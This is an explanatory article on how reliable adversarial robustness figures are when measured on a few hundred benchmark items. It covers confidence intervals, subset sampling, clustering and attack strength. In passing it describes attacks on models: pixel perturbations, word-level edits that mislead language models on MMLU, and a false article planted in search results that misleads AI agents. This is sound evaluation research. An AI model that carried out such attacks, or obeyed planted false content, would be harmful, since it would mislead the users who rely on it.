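# Statistical reliability of adversarial robustness results measured on a few hundred samples

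## What an accuracy drop on a few hundred samples measures

Adversarial robustness is how well a machine-learning model keeps giving correct answers when someone deliberately alters its inputs to make it fail. Researchers usually measure it on a benchmark, a published test set with an answer key. They run the model on the original questions or images and on altered versions, then report how far accuracy falls. Finding harmful alterations takes far more computing than running the model on the originals, so many studies attack only about 500 items from a benchmark that may hold thousands. The reported drop is therefore an estimate, and a different selection of items would have given a somewhat different result.

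Below, an item is one question or image. The full benchmark is the whole published test set of N items, and the subset is the n items that researchers attacked.

### Attacks on images and on text

An image classifier assigns a picture to one of a fixed list of classes. An attack on it adds a small disturbance to the pixel values. In *Robust CLIP*, Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues (2024) define an adversarial image z, for an image x with correct label y, as a valid image that the classifier assigns to a class other than y and that differs from x by at most ε in any pixel value. They use limits of 2/255 and 4/255, or two and four steps on the usual scale of 256 brightness levels. They judge that nobody can see the smaller change, but that a user paying close attention could notice the larger one. To find z, the attacker typically works out which way to move each pixel value to increase the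 model's error, takes a small step that way, pulls the image back inside the limit and repeats.

Text cannot be adjusted in very fine steps, so attacks on language models swap characters or words, or rephrase whole sentences. In *Selective Adversarial Attacks on LLM Benchmarks*, Dubrovsky, Gubina and colleagues (2025) attacked three open models on MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark covering 57 academic and professional subjects. Their software could edit the question and the instruction but not the four answer options, and constraints kept the meaning and grammar close to the original. After each edit, it used the probability the model gave to each option to guide the search, stopping when the model chose a wrong answer or the candidate edits ran out. Word replacements cut the accuracy of one model, Qwen2-7B, from 74% to 52%, and character-level edits cut it to 59%.

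### Clean accuracy, robust accuracy and the denominator

Clean accuracy is the share of items the model answers correctly without an attack, and robust accuracy is the share it answers correctly under attack. The accuracy drop is clean accuracy minus robust accuracy, in percentage points. For example, if a model answers 400 of 500 items correctly without an attack and 300 under attack, its clean accuracy is 80%, its robust accuracy is 60%, and the drop is 20 points.

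The attack success rate is the share of attacked items on which the attack succeeds. Many researchers attack only the items the model initially gets right, since it already gets the others wrong. In the example, the attack succeeds on 100 of these 400 items, for a success rate of 25%. The same 100 items are 20% of the whole subset. Both figures are correct, so a report that gives either one without its denominator is ambiguous.

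The 25% also depends on the assumption that all 300 items answered correctly under attack were answered correctly before it. Alterations sometimes turn a wrong answer into a right one. When Dubrovsky and colleagues searched for edits that would hurt Mistral-7B and spare two other models, accuracy rose from 69% to 71% for one of those two, Llama-3.1-8B. If some items in the example had gone from wrong to right, the attack would have broken more than 100 of the original 400.

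Terminology varies. HEART Library's *Evaluation Metrics*, a documentation page for a robustness-testing toolkit, uses "robust" for performance when all samples are attacked and "adversarial" for performance when only the initially correct samples are attacked. By these definitions, the example has a robust accuracy of 60% and an adversarial accuracy of 75%. The page also says that the difference between clean accuracy and either figure indicates how robust the model is. This is poor advice for adversarial accuracy, which needs to be compared with 100%. Subtracting 75% from the clean accuracy of 80% gives 5 points, which is not the share of any set of samples, and an attack that never succeeded would give an adversarial accuracy of 100% and a "drop" of minus 20 points.

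The choice of denominator can reverse a ranking. Schlarmann and colleagues compared two methods for hardening CLIP, a model that matches images with text: the older TeCoA and their own FARE. On the Cars dataset, with attacks limited to 2/255, accuracy fell from 50.1% to 22.2% for one TeCoA version and from 63.8% to 30.0% for one FARE version. TeCoA therefore lost fewer points (27.9 against 33.8) but a larger share of its clean accuracy (56% against 53%). Which method lost less depends on whether the reader cares about all images or only those the model classified correctly before the attack.

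The accuracies before and after an attack should be measured on the same items. One table in the MMLU study lists a 36-point drop for Qwen2-7B, from 74% to 38%. The 74% is the model's score across all subjects, but according to a note to the table, the 38% comes from college chemistry questions alone. Chemistry may be harder for this model, so some of the gap may not come from the attack.

### Why studies attack only a few hundred items

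Computing a clean score can take as little as one model call per item. An attack is a search, and each step requires at least one more call. Schlarmann and colleagues attacked vision-language models with seven and nine billion parameters, running 100 iterations for each of several reference captions or answers. They dropped images as soon as the score fell below a threshold, then repeated the attack at higher numerical precision on the rest, so an image that withstood every attack took hundreds of passes through the model. They needed 10,000 iterations to force a model to output a particular sentence chosen by the attacker, and they tried each of six sentences on only 25 images.

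Attacking fewer items is usually a better way to save computing than weakening the attack, because researchers can calculate the size of the random error that a smaller sample adds. A weaker attack biases the result in the model's favour, and researchers can't tell by how much from the result alone. The same forced-sentence attack was much less successful with 500 iterations than with 10,000, so using 500 would have made the models look safer than they were.

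Defences that involve randomness take even more computation to attack. Nie, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification*, tested DiffPure, a defence that adds noise to each incoming image and then removes it with a generative model before classification. Because the noise differs every time, their attack averaged over 20 random runs to find a direction that worked in general. They measured clean accuracy on the whole test set but robust accuracy on a fixed random subset of 512 images, citing the computation the attacks required. Schlarmann and colleagues did much the same for vision-language models, using 500 randomly sampled images for the attacks and all available samples for the clean scores. In these studies, the difference between the published clean and robust figures also depends on whether the subset happened to be easier or harder than the rest.

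Dubrovsky and colleagues also cited the computation required when they limited their study to a ready-made split of 285 MMLU questions. Delattre, Caillon and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing*, used 500 images from ImageNet and 1,000 from CIFAR-10, two standard image benchmarks. Their main figure is certified accuracy, the share of images for which a correct prediction is proven to survive any disturbance up to a given size. It is measured without running an attack. The proof is statistical and requires classifying 10,000 noisy copies of each image, which means five million classifications for 500 images. The copies make the result for each image more precise, but they don't reduce the uncertainty that comes from testing only 500 images.

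### The sampling error of a single accuracy

The standard error is the typical distance between an estimate and its target that the random choice of items causes. For one accuracy it follows from a short calculation. Score each item 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong, so that the accuracy is the average score. If the true share of correct answers is p, the score of a randomly chosen item has variance p(1 − p), and the average over n independently chosen items has variance p(1 − p)/n. The standard error is the square root of that. Since nobody knows p, the observed accuracy s takes its place, which gives the formula in Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*:

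standard error = √(s(1 − s)/n)

For the robust accuracy in the example this is √(0.6 × 0.4/500) = 0.022, or 2.2 percentage points.

A 95% confidence interval is a range built by a method that contains the target in 95% of repeated draws. With a few hundred items, the interval usually extends 1.96 standard errors to either side of the estimate. For the estimate of 60%, that is a margin of about ±4.3 points, or an interval from 55.7% to 64.3%. The clean accuracy of 80% has a standard error of 1.8 points and a margin of ±3.5. The margin shrinks in proportion to the square root of the number of items, so halving it takes four times as many.

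The table uses the formula to calculate margins for the sample sizes above, assuming 60% accuracy in every row. The studies did not report these margins.

| Study | Items | Standard error at 60% (points) | 95% margin (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dubrovsky and colleagues | 285 | 2.9 | ±5.7 |
| Schlarmann and colleagues | 500 | 2.2 | ±4.3 |
| Delattre and colleagues, ImageNet | 500 | 2.2 | ±4.3 |
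| Nie and colleagues | 512 | 2.2 | ±4.2 |
| Delattre and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 1.5 | ±3.0 |

The formula holds only for scores of 0 or 1. Schlarmann and colleagues grade image captions with CIDEr, a similarity score that can exceed 100. For such scores, Miller uses the general formula, which divides the standard deviation of the item scores by √n.

A published "±" may not include this sampling error. Nie and colleagues report a robust accuracy of 70.64 ± 0.39% for one classifier on 512 CIFAR-10 images. The formula gives a standard error of 2.0 points for that sample size, about five times as large. The 0.39 probably describes variation between runs on the same fixed subset. Repeated runs measure how much the random noise in the defence affects the result, but not how much it would change with a different 512 images.

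Both accuracies are measured on the same samples, so their errors are correlated, and the calculation of the drop's error has to account for that.

### What the figure might be an estimate of

A standard error describes how far an estimate typically falls from the quantity it estimates, and readers may take a robust accuracy of 60% as an estimate of different quantities. One is the accuracy the model would have had if the researchers had attacked the full benchmark. Another is its robust accuracy on new questions of the same kind, for which the benchmark is only a stand-in. A third is its accuracy against an attacker who uses some other method.

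The full-benchmark score, the easiest case, is a definite number that anyone with enough computing power could check by attacking all N items. If the researchers drew the subset at random, that alone justifies the calculation, regardless of how the benchmark was built or how good its questions are. The 512 images in the DiffPure study were drawn at random. A ready-made split such as the 285 MMLU questions may not be a random sample of the benchmark, because its compilers may have chosen it with other aims.

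Estimating scores on the wider population of questions requires a further assumption. Miller explicitly assumes that a benchmark's questions were drawn at random from an infinite, unseen "super-population" of possible questions. No one has a list of that population, and benchmark authors generally write or collect their questions rather than sampling them. Random sampling therefore justifies using a subset to estimate the score on the full benchmark, but whether the result extends to the wider population is a matter of judgement.

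*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026) presents the statistical framework for evaluations developed at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). NIST's announcement of the publication, *New Report*, names the two quantities benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the fixed set of questions in a benchmark, and generalized accuracy, which is performance across the broader universe of similar questions. The NIST team evaluated 22 language models on three benchmarks. Intervals for generalized accuracy were wider because they include the uncertainty about which questions ended up in the benchmark, and two models could differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. In the hypothetical study, for example, if the benchmark contained only those 500 items, the 60% would be the exact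 full-benchmark score, assuming that a repeat of the attack gave the same results, and the ±4.3 points would apply only to the wider population.

The wider population may also differ from the benchmark. One reason is contamination, the presence of test questions in a model's training data. *Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education* (2026) distinguishes the population score under the benchmark's own distribution from performance under an idealized distribution that excludes contamination as far as possible. A larger sample gives a better estimate of the population score but does not narrow the gap between the two. Dubrovsky and colleagues concede that parts of MMLU may overlap with the training data of the models they attacked. If a model has memorized the original wording of a question, a small edit could remove that advantage, and the drop would then exceed what the same edits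 cause on fresh questions. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) argues that, under certain conditions, a benchmark score is a sound estimate of a model's expected error on the problem the benchmark poses, but that a claim about progress on image classification in general goes beyond statistical estimation and needs other kinds of argument.

The margin of error from sampling does not account for attacks that the researchers did not try. Nie and colleagues reproduce results for a CIFAR-10 classifier trained against attacks that limit the change to any single pixel value. Its accuracy was 86.8% on clean images, 49.0% under the type of attack used in training, 19.2% under attacks that limit the total change across the image, and 4.8% under attacks that distort the image spatially. On 500 images, the 49.0% would have a margin of error of ±4.4 points, while changing the attack lowered accuracy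 by 30 to 44 points. Testing every image in the benchmark would remove the sampling error but not the differences between attacks.

Measured robust accuracy also tends to be too high, because an attack that fails on an item does not prove that every attack would fail. It is at best an upper bound on accuracy against the strongest attacker within the same limits. Delattre and colleagues acknowledge that a stronger attack than the one they ran alongside their proofs, or one aimed directly at the defended classifier, would probably have given lower figures. Certified accuracy instead gives a lower bound. For each certified image, with the risk of error set at 0.1%, the guarantee covers every disturbance up to the stated size, even those not yet thought of, but not larger ones.

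## Drawing a subset that can stand for the benchmark

The 2.2-point standard error calculated for 500 items at 60% accuracy is valid only if the researchers chose the items at random. Many published subsets instead consist of the first items in a file, items taken at a fixed interval, or a split made for another purpose. How researchers draw the subset determines whether the formula applies, whether the average needs to be weighted, and sometimes whether the subset supports any conclusion about the rest of the benchmark.

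### Ways of drawing items

In a simple random sample, every possible set of n items has the same chance of selection. Averaged over all possible draws, the subset's accuracy equals the full-benchmark accuracy, however the file is ordered. The standard error formula applies, though it slightly overstates the error when the subset is a sizeable share of the benchmark, which the finite-population correction adjusts for. A single draw can still cover the classes unevenly. For example, ImageNet's validation set has 50 images in each of 1,000 classes, and a random draw of 1,000 images would miss about 364 classes on average. These gaps do not bias the estimate, and the standard error already accounts for the random variation in which classes are drawn.

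The first n items are as good as a random sample only if the file's order is unrelated to the model's performance. If a file lists ImageNet class by class, the first 500 images cover only ten classes, so the result doesn't measure performance on the other 990.

Däubener, Krueger and colleagues (2024), in *Integrating uncertainty quantification into randomized smoothing based robustness guarantees*, avoided this problem by taking images at fixed intervals. Certification took up to 100,000 noisy copies per image, and they ran it only on every 10th image of CIFAR-10 and every 50th of ImageNet. They chose a threshold on a separate set of images, taking the first 1,000 from CIFAR-10 but every 55th from ImageNet, because the ImageNet file is ordered by class. ImageNet has 50 images per class, so taking every 50th gives one image from each class.

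Taking every kth item from a file is called systematic sampling. If the starting point is random, every item has a 1 in k chance of selection, and the accuracy estimate is unbiased or very nearly so. However, a single subset does not show how much the k possible subsets differ, so the standard error cannot be calculated exactly from it. The usual formula tends to overstate the error when neighbouring items are alike, as in a file sorted by class. It can understate the error badly when the file has a repeating pattern. For example, if a benchmark stores ten phrasings of each question in a fixed order, taking every tenth row selects the same type of phrasing each time.

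A researcher can balance a sample deliberately by stratifying it, which means sorting the items into groups called strata, such as classes or subjects, and drawing at random within each. If the number drawn is proportional to the size of the stratum, the plain average is unbiased, and only differences within strata contribute to the error. Suppose robust accuracy is 80% in one half of a benchmark and 40% in the other. Drawing 250 items from each half gives a standard error of 2.0 points, against 2.2 for a simple random sample of 500. The gain in precision is small, but stratifying also ensures that every group is represented.

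*TurkishMMLU* (2024), a school-subject benchmark with 9,807 test questions, uses a stratified subset because the full set was expensive to run. The subset contains 100 random questions from each of nine subjects, spread evenly over school grades. The benchmark also has 225 development questions, 25 per subject, picked by hand to match its mix of grades and difficulty. Only the random subset has a sampling error that can be calculated. People who choose by hand may prefer short or clearly worded questions, and matching on grade and difficulty does not remove that preference. If short questions are harder to attack, a set with too many of them will understate the drop in accuracy by an unknown amount. Extending a result from hand-picked questions to others is therefore a matter of judgement.

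### The 285 MMLU questions

The 285 questions that Dubrovsky and colleagues attacked are MMLU's development split. This split has five questions for each of the 57 subjects, according to the paper that introduced the benchmark, *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (2020).

The development split is not a random sample of the test set. The compilers put the 285 development questions, 1,540 validation questions and 14,079 test questions into separate sets, so no test question could be in the development split. The proportion of questions from each subject also differs. The test set has at least 100 questions per subject and an average of 247. A subject with 100 questions makes up 0.7% of the test set but 1.8% of the development split.

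Reweighting can correct the proportions. If W is a subject's share of the test set and p its accuracy in the subset, the estimate is the sum of W × p over all subjects. When the items within each subject are a random draw, its standard error is:

standard error = √(Σ W² p(1 − p)/(n − 1))

Here n is the number of items drawn from the subject. With five questions, a subject's accuracy can only be a multiple of 20%, so the individual values are very rough, although their errors partly cancel in the sum.

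Weights matter only if the subset's subject proportions differ from the target's and the drop varies between subjects. Suppose mathematics makes up 20% of a benchmark and loses 30 points under attack, while everything else loses 15. The full-benchmark drop is 18 points. Without weights, a subset split equally between the two groups would show a drop of 22.5 points.

The right weights also depend on how the benchmark calculates its score. *An Improved Traditional Chinese Evaluation Suite for Foundation Model* (2024) averages accuracy within each subject, then over the subjects in each of four categories, then over the categories. Humanities has 1,763 of the 20,118 test questions and the category "Other" has 8,939, yet each counts for a quarter of the final score. The 285 MMLU questions, five per subject, need weights to estimate accuracy over all test questions, but not to estimate an unweighted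 average of subject scores.

Weighting cannot correct for differences in how the development and test questions were chosen. If MMLU's compilers assigned questions to the splits at random within each subject, the development split is a stratified sample of the same pool, and the weighted result is a fair estimate for the test set. But the development questions are meant to serve as worked examples in prompts, and the compilers may have chosen them for clarity, as *TurkishMMLU* may also have done. The drop measured for Qwen2-7B therefore applies to these 285 questions, and whether it holds for the test set depends on how they were chosen.

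### Clusters and the design effect

The standard error formula also assumes that the results are independent. This assumption fails when results come in clusters, such as several questions about one passage or ten altered versions of one question. If the model fails on one version, it will probably fail on others, so each additional version adds less information than a new question would.

Suppose every cluster contains m results, each with variance σ², and the correlation between any two results in a cluster is ρ. The sum of a cluster's results then has variance mσ² + m(m − 1)ρσ², because each of the m(m − 1) ordered pairs contributes ρσ². For independent results it would be mσ². The ratio between them is the design effect:

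design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

ρ is the intraclass correlation, the share of total variance that lies between clusters. It is 0 if results in a cluster are no more alike than any others, and 1 if they are always identical. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) takes the design effect from Leslie Kish's 1965 work on survey sampling and recommends using the average cluster size when clusters differ in size. The standard error grows with the square root of the design effect, so a design effect of 1.5 widens a confidence interval by about 22%.

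For example, testing 500 items with 10 perturbations each gives 5,000 results. If the correlation ρ between results on the same item is 0.5, the design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.5 = 5.5, so the results are worth about 5,000/5.5 = 909 independent ones. At 60% accuracy, the margin of error is ±3.2 points, compared with ±1.4 for 5,000 independent results. Adding perturbations soon helps very little, because with ρ at 0.5 even an unlimited number per item would be worth only 1,000 independent results. Any further gain has to come from new items.

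Repeated runs of a model on the same input tend to have a high ρ. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) measured a ρ between 0.50 and 0.93 for models that judged each answer ten times, so the ten judgements carried as much information as 1.07 to 1.81 independent ones. The extreme case is a model whose output barely varies, as in *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values that presents each of 225 short scenarios 30 times with the model's randomness turned off. Counting all 6,750 runs as independent would make the standard error about 5.5 times too small, so the study averages the runs for each scenario first.

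Large clusters can matter even when ρ is low. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) considers attack prompts written from a limited number of templates. With 25 prompts per template and ρ at 0.1, the design effect is 3.4, so the prompts carry about 29% as much information as the same number of independent prompts. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) treats the 14 subjects of the MMLU-Pro benchmark as clusters of about 859 questions and examines the differences between models with neighbouring ranks. The median ρ was 0.001, but that was enough for a design effect of 1.88, and the design effect for one pair of models reached 31.5.

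Whether those MMLU-Pro figures apply depends on what the researcher wants to infer. For an estimate of the MMLU-Pro score, the benchmark's 14 subjects are strata, and drawing questions from each one reduces the error. The subjects act as clusters only if the researcher draws some and leaves out others, or wants to generalize to subjects outside the benchmark.

### Standard errors for clustered results

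A researcher who already has the results does not need to know ρ. Miller gives a clustered standard error that uses the item scores directly:

clustered standard error = √(SE² + (1/n²) Σ (sᵢ − s̄)(sⱼ − s̄))

SE is the ordinary standard error, s̄ is the average score, and the sum runs over all ordered pairs of different results in the same cluster. A pair adds to the sum if both scores are above average or both are below, and subtracts from it if one is above and the other below. If scores within clusters are unrelated, the terms roughly cancel, leaving approximately the ordinary standard error.

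Miller calculated both standard errors for Anthropic models on three benchmarks. DROP and RACE-H have several questions about each passage, and MGSM has 250 mathematics questions, each in ten languages. The last column of the table is calculated by dividing the number of questions by the square of Miller's ratio.

| Benchmark | Questions | Clusters | Ordinary standard error | Clustered standard error | Ratio | Equivalent independent questions |
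|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | 9,622 | 588 | 0.44 | 1.34 | 3.05 | about 1,030 |
| MGSM | 2,500 | 250 | 0.86 | 1.62 | 1.88 | about 710 |
| RACE-H | 3,498 | 1,045 | 0.46 | 0.51 | 1.10 | about 2,890 |

DROP has by far the most questions but carries less information than RACE-H, because it has about 16 questions per passage while RACE-H has about three. MGSM is the closest to a robustness test, since ten translations of a question resemble ten perturbations of it. Its ratio implies a ρ of about 0.28.

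A simpler method is to average the results in each cluster and analyse the averages. *DiagnosticIQ* (2026), a benchmark on the maintenance of industrial equipment, generates about 45 questions from each of 118 expert rules. Comparing its top two models on 5,180 separate questions gave a p-value of 0.154, the probability of a gap at least that large if the models were equally good. Comparing their averages for 116 rules gave 0.507. Neither result is significant, but the first makes the evidence for a real difference look stronger than it is. Averaging also gives each rule equal weight, however many questions it has, so the two tests do not measure exactly the same gap.

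### How few sources are too few

Clustered standard errors tend to be too small when a subset has only a handful of clusters, because it then contains little information about how much clusters differ. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) fixed the number of problems, varied the number of sources they came from, and tested whether earlier results from other problems or other systems could predict how much the scores would spread.

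The first test used GSM-Symbolic, a dataset that Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) built from 100 grade-school mathematics questions. They turned each question into a template with replaceable names and numbers, then generated 50 variants of each to make 50 test sets of 100 questions. One model's accuracy differed by more than 12 points between its best and worst sets, and another's by about 15. Large gaps are expected between the best and worst of 50 sets, and a 12-point range corresponds to a standard deviation of only about 2.7 points. That is less than the 4 points expected for 100 independent questions at 80% accuracy, probably because all 50 sets share the same templates. For the same reason, averaging over the sets does not reduce the uncertainty from starting with only 100 questions.

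Qiu used 250 templates, which cover the 100 original questions at up to three difficulty levels. Qiu then ran a small mathematics model 64 times on each of 20 variants per template. Every simulated evaluation contained 100 problems with the same mix of difficulty and scored each problem on 16 of the runs. The target was the score over the whole pool. The table gives the results of 1,000 draws per design. Coverage is the share of nominal 95% intervals that contained the target. For the last column, Qiu calculated the intervals by repeatedly resampling whole templates from the evaluated set, which serves the same purpose as clustered standard errors.

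| Templates × variants | Standard deviation of the score (points) | Coverage, ordinary interval | Coverage, resampling templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 × 1 | 2.7 | 99% | 98% |
| 50 × 2 | 3.9 | 92% | 97% |
| 20 × 5 | 6.6 | 69% | 93% |
| 10 × 10 | 9.2 | 51% | 85% |

The ordinary intervals were about 13.5 points wide in every design, even though the spread had more than tripled. With ten templates, they missed the target about half the time. Because roughly three quarters of the variance lay between templates, going from five to ten problems per template would lower the standard deviation by only about 2%.

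Qiu estimated ρ from 15 of the original questions, used it to forecast the spread, and compared the forecast with results on the other 85, over 20 random splits. The median forecast for the ratio of the 10 × 10 design's spread to the 100 × 1 design's was 3.49, and the measured ratio was 3.52. Errors on individual splits ranged from −13% to +16%. The textbook design effect gave only 2.77 because it doesn't account for how much of the pool the 100 × 1 design used up, including 30 of the 40 hardest templates, which made that design's spread unusually small. The textbook value is still the right factor for widening the ordinary interval, because that interval doesn't include the reduction either. After widening, coverage was between 93% and 98% in the designs with fewer than 100 templates.

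The second test used SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks from 12 software repositories, and the published task-by-task results of 129 AI systems. Clustering was much weaker here, with a median ρ of 0.034. For an evaluation of 40 tasks, the standard deviation rose from 7.1 points with randomly chosen tasks to 9.0 with 20 tasks from each of two repositories. The 40 tasks from two repositories therefore gave about as precise an estimate as 26 random ones. When the design used at least two repositories, results from ten earlier systems predicted the median increase for the other 119 to within 3%, and results from only three were nearly as accurate. The predictions work for a typical system but not for every system, because ρ varied roughly tenfold between systems.

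Subsets of SWE-bench can also give biased scores, and widening the intervals does not remove the bias. Qiu's designs gave every eligible repository the same chance of selection, so tasks from small repositories were overrepresented, and scores averaged 3 to 4 points below the 500-task result. Reweighting the drawn tasks by difficulty removed most of this gap. A design that draws all 40 tasks from one repository can only use the three repositories with that many tasks, so tasks from the other nine are never selected. Resampling repositories in that design gave intervals that never contained the target, because every resample contains the same single repository.

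The correction failed for a different kind of score. In the results above, a problem's score was the share of runs that solved it. When Qiu instead counted a problem as solved if any of 16 runs succeeded, the widened intervals covered the target only 85% of the time with 20 templates and 76% with ten. The estimates of ρ ranged from 0.00 to 0.61 depending on the split. The correction may also fail in robustness studies, which often use the same form of score, counting an item as broken if any of several attacks succeeds.

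Qiu also found that a good forecast does not prove that shared sources cause the spread. On MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems without source labels, the formula worked fairly well when each combination of subject and difficulty was treated as a cluster. But the extra spread disappeared once every draw had the same mix of subjects and difficulty, so stratification would have solved the problem. In a first analysis of a benchmark made by perturbing existing items, variants of the same original question ended up in both the pilot and test data, which made the correction for the any-of-16 score look better than it was. Splitting the data by original question avoids this.

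The GSM-Symbolic results come from one small model, and neither test involved an attack. The value of ρ under attack could be quite different, and researchers would have to estimate it from attacked items.

### Repeated queries in an attack study

Shah and Ozgur (2026), in *Synthetic Web*, report the results of an attack experiment with and without adjusting for clusters. They generated four artificial collections of websites, which they call worlds, and asked AI agents 587 questions that required searching them. The attack placed one false article at the top of the first search results. The agents answered each question ten times per condition, giving 5,870 results in each. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 65.1% to 18.2% under attack.

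Their significance test treats all 5,870 results as independent and puts the drop at more than 51 standard errors. The same assumption gives a narrow confidence interval, about ±1.25 points, for accuracy without the attack. Their cluster-robust analysis instead uses 40 averages, one for each combination of world and repetition. This widens the interval to ±3.0 points without the attack, but only to ±1.1 under attack.

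The 40 averages, one for each combination of world and repetition, are not independent, because each question contributes to ten of them. For inference about further questions from these four worlds, the question is the natural cluster. The design effect formula would then give a margin of ±2.9 points if ρ were 0.5, and ±3.9 if all ten answers to a question always agreed.

Conclusions about newly generated worlds are much less certain. A margin of ±3.0 implies that the 40 averages had a standard deviation of about 9 points. Chance variation between repetitions of the same questions should produce at most about 4 points, so most of the spread probably comes from differences between worlds. With four worlds, a rough calculation puts the margin for GPT-5's accuracy without the attack near ±16 points. These corrections don't cast serious doubt on a 47-point drop, but a five-point drop could look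 conclusive in the first analysis even if a better one wouldn't support it.

### What to record

A reader can judge a subset only if the researchers record how they drew it. The most useful record is the list of item identifiers, which lets others attack the same items, check the balance of subjects and look for near-duplicates. Researchers should also publish the random seed, the number that fixes the sequence of random choices, and the code that used it. The seed shows that nobody picked the items by hand, but it may not reproduce the draw if the software or the order of the items in the file has changed. For a systematic sample, researchers should publish the interval, the starting position and the version of the file instead of the seed.

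The record should give the number of items available and the number drawn in each stratum, since reweighting the result requires both. For clustered data, it should also label each result with its source, such as the passage, the template or the original question behind a perturbation.

Exclusions can change what the result describes. Shah and Ozgur removed every question that GPT-5 answered correctly without searching in at least two of four trials, so their accuracies apply to questions that this model could not reliably answer from memory. Researchers also exclude items when they attack only those the model initially gets right, or drop those on which the attack software crashed. The record should include each exclusion rule, the number of items it removed, and whether the researchers set it before seeing the results.

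The record of a subset should also identify the items used for tuning. Däubener and colleagues report CIFAR-10 accuracies that are multiples of 1/900, which suggests that they excluded the 1,000 threshold-setting images from the evaluation. Their ImageNet accuracies, however, are consistent with an evaluation on a full 1,000 images. If the selections of every 50th and every 55th image started at the same point, about 90 images were used both to set the threshold and to test the result. A published list of identifiers would show whether this happened.

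## Running the attack so that the drop measures the attack

A random subset and a correct standard error address the error from choosing which items to attack, but running the attack and scoring the answers can introduce biases that attacking more items doesn't reduce. An attack can miss failures that exist, which makes a model look more robust than it is. A language model can also get a question wrong on a second try for reasons unrelated to the attack, which makes it look too fragile.

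### Attacks that miss existing failures

*Understanding the Error in Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Xia, Li and colleagues, 2021) traces the overestimation of robust accuracy to three compromises. Nobody can search every change that a person would overlook, so researchers search a simpler set, such as all images within ε of the original. The search also needs a slope to follow, and whether a prediction is right or wrong doesn't provide one, so the search maximizes a smooth measure of error called a surrogate loss. Finally, the search may stop before it reaches the maximum.

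An attack can raise the surrogate loss a lot without changing the classifier's prediction. Xia and colleagues found failed attacks that had raised the loss as much as successful ones. In the failed attacks, the classifier's confidence had spread over several classes, but no wrong class had overtaken the right one.

To measure the error, they tested five image classifiers hardened by training on attacked CIFAR-10 images. They used worst-case scoring, which counts an image as robust only if the classifier labels it correctly without an attack and under every attack tried. The first classifier's robust accuracy was 62.3% under one standard attack. Adding four attacks computed on other models lowered this to 61.9%, and repeating all five attacks with 22 loss functions lowered it to 56.5%. The limit on the change to each pixel stayed the same throughout. Each of the five classifiers lost between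 5.2 and 6.3 points in total.

A confidence interval would not have revealed this. The 62.3% has a calculated margin of ±4.2 points on 500 images and ±0.9 on all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images, and both intervals exclude 56.5%. The larger sample only gives a more precise estimate of how the classifier performs against a weak attack.

Xia and colleagues also report that robust accuracy fell to 0.9% over all 660 tests. Most of that fall came when they limited the sum of the changes over the image instead of the largest change to any pixel, which lowered the figure from 56.5% to 3.5%. The 0.9% is therefore the accuracy against a less restricted attacker, and only the first few points of the fall show what a better search finds within the original limit.

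Averaging accuracy over several attacks can make a classifier look more robust than it is. In the 110 tests that shared the original limit, the first classifier's average accuracy was 77.6%, although the standard attack alone had reduced it to 62.3%. Most of the added tests were weaker, which raised the average. Worst-case scoring avoids this because an extra attack can only lower the result or leave it unchanged.

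The software can matter as much as the choice of attack. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (Cinà, Pintor and colleagues, 2025) describes AttackBench, which ran 102 attacks on nine neural networks with a fixed budget of queries. For each attack, it plots robust accuracy against the size of the permitted change, then compares the curve with the lowest accuracy that any attack reached at each size. An attack that always matches the lowest accuracy has an "optimality" of 100%. APGD, a widely used attack, scored 90.9% on CIFAR-10 in one software library and 26% in another. This gap in optimality does not translate directly into points of accuracy drop, but two teams could report the same attack and reach very different conclusions about the same model. Cinà and colleagues attribute such gaps to details like the number of restarts and the loss function, and also found implementations that crashed under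 certain conditions.

Researchers can check an attack by running it on an undefended model. Xia and colleagues set each perturbation limit at the size where their attack brought an ordinary classifier below 1% accuracy. If another attack leaves such a classifier with 30% accuracy at the same limit, that attack is too weak. Researchers can also add steps, restarts and loss functions until robust accuracy stops falling, although this uses computation that could have gone to testing more items. Even then, a stable figure is weak evidence of robustness if the defence hides the gradient that all the attacks follow. The report should at least name the library and its version, the loss function, and the number of steps and restarts.

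### Randomness in the model's answers

A language model usually chooses each piece of text at random, according to probabilities it has calculated. It therefore has a success probability on each item, and a single run shows only one draw. Miller splits the variance of an average score accordingly:

variance = (Var(x) + E[σ²])/n

Here x is an item's success probability, so Var(x) is the part of the variance that comes from the choice of items. E[σ²] is the average variance of a single answer around x, which comes from the randomness of answers.

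In Miller's example, each item's success probability x is drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, so Var(x) is 1/12. A single answer adds variance x(1 − x), which averages 1/6 across items, for a total of 1/4. If the model answers each item K times and the researcher averages the scores, the 1/6 shrinks to 1/(6K). With four answers, the total is 1/12 + 1/24 = 1/8, half the original. Repeats can remove at most two thirds of the variance, because the 1/12 remains.

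For 500 items, the standard error would be 2.2 points with one answer per item, 1.6 with four and 1.3 with an unlimited number. With four answers per item, the researcher has to calculate the standard error from the 500 item averages. Treating the 2,000 answers as independent would give 1.1 points instead of 1.6, which is the same mistake as ignoring clusters.

With one answer per item, the usual formula √(s(1 − s)/n) already includes the variance from both the choice of items and the randomness of answers. Random answers therefore don't make the ordinary interval too narrow, but averaging several answers per item can make the estimate more precise, sometimes much more so when two sets of results share the same items. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compared many pairs of models and found that the randomness of answers usually added more uncertainty to the difference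 between them than the choice of questions did. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, averaging repeated answers cut the standard error of a typical difference from 4 points to between 1 and 2. A comparison of clean and attacked answers also uses each item twice, so it may benefit in the same way, but Wang did not test attacks.

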